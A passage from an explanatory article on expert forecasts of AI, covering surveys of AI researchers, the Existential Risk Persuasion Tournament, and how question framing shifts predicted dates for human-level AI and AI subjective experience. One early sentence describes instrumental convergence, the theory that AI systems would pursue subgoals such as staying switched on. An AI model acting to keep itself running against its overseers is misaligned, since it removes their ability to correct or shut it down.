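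Field also asked the experts which AI safety ideas they knew. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew such ideas tended to be more concerned about catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety.

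Experts can be unimpressed by a forecast because its style is too familiar. One participant objected to a reading that extrapolated improvements by orders of magnitude, comparing it to Kurzweil's books. Past forecasts can therefore affect how people receive new ones, even those made by someone else.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI.

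Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. They support this with the finding that people strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This resembles the economists' models in which forecasters exaggerate more when nobody can check. But the forecasts could also be sincere, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people should give a low risk for the next few years and a high one for the century.

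Experts may respond more to events than to arguments. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In similar surveys, the date was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so it moved 13 years closer in about one year after barely changing in six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, but so did two widely publicized open letters about AI's dangers. The surveys can't separate the effect of seeing better AI from that of hearing more people talk about it.

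### Two ways to ask for a date

The 2047 date also depends on how the researchers asked the question. They asked half of the participants for the chance that something would happen within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years question). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities question).

Someone with a settled forecast should give matching answers whether asked for a probability or a timeframe. If they think an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, they should say "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance.

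In practice, the answers differed by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50%. That point was 17 years away for people who had supplied the years and 34 for those who had supplied the probabilities. The researchers didn't know which method was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

They also asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every *task*, better and more cheaply than people.

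| Question | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, participants supply the years | About 2040 |
| Every task, participants supply the probabilities | About 2057 |
| Every task, both versions combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both versions combined | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task. If jobs consist of tasks, it should be no later, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

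Some participants may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked to consider only what was feasible. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasting when they write that the later date requires economic deployment. Fors Connolly and colleagues also asked about jobs in their Swedish survey, and they acknowledge that this may have made respondents more sceptical.

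"Experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is one of several headlines the same survey could support, with dates from about 2040 to 2116. It also leaves out the researchers' uncertainty. Their combined forecast gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Individual forecasts varied widely, yet 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

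How a question is asked doesn't always have such a large effect. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to perceive and feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). When they fitted a curve to each person's answers, the date at which people thought the chance would reach 50% did not differ significantly between the two ways of asking.

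The answers for high probabilities were less consistent. Members of the public who were asked for probabilities gave a median 60% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100, but those asked for years gave a median date of 2075 for a 90% chance. One reason may be that people asked for years couldn't answer "never". The public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%. Someone with that view can't put the chance above 75% by any date, so they have no correct year to give for 90%.

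The public's forecast also depends on which average is used. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2179 because a few people gave extremely late dates.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess what others would say. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the others actually gave, although each group guessed its own members' answers accurately when the question fixed the probabilities. One possible explanation is that people mostly hear early dates, since public predictions of AI have tended to be earlier than survey answers. If so, a famous forecast could change what people think others expect, even if it doesn't change what they expect themselves.
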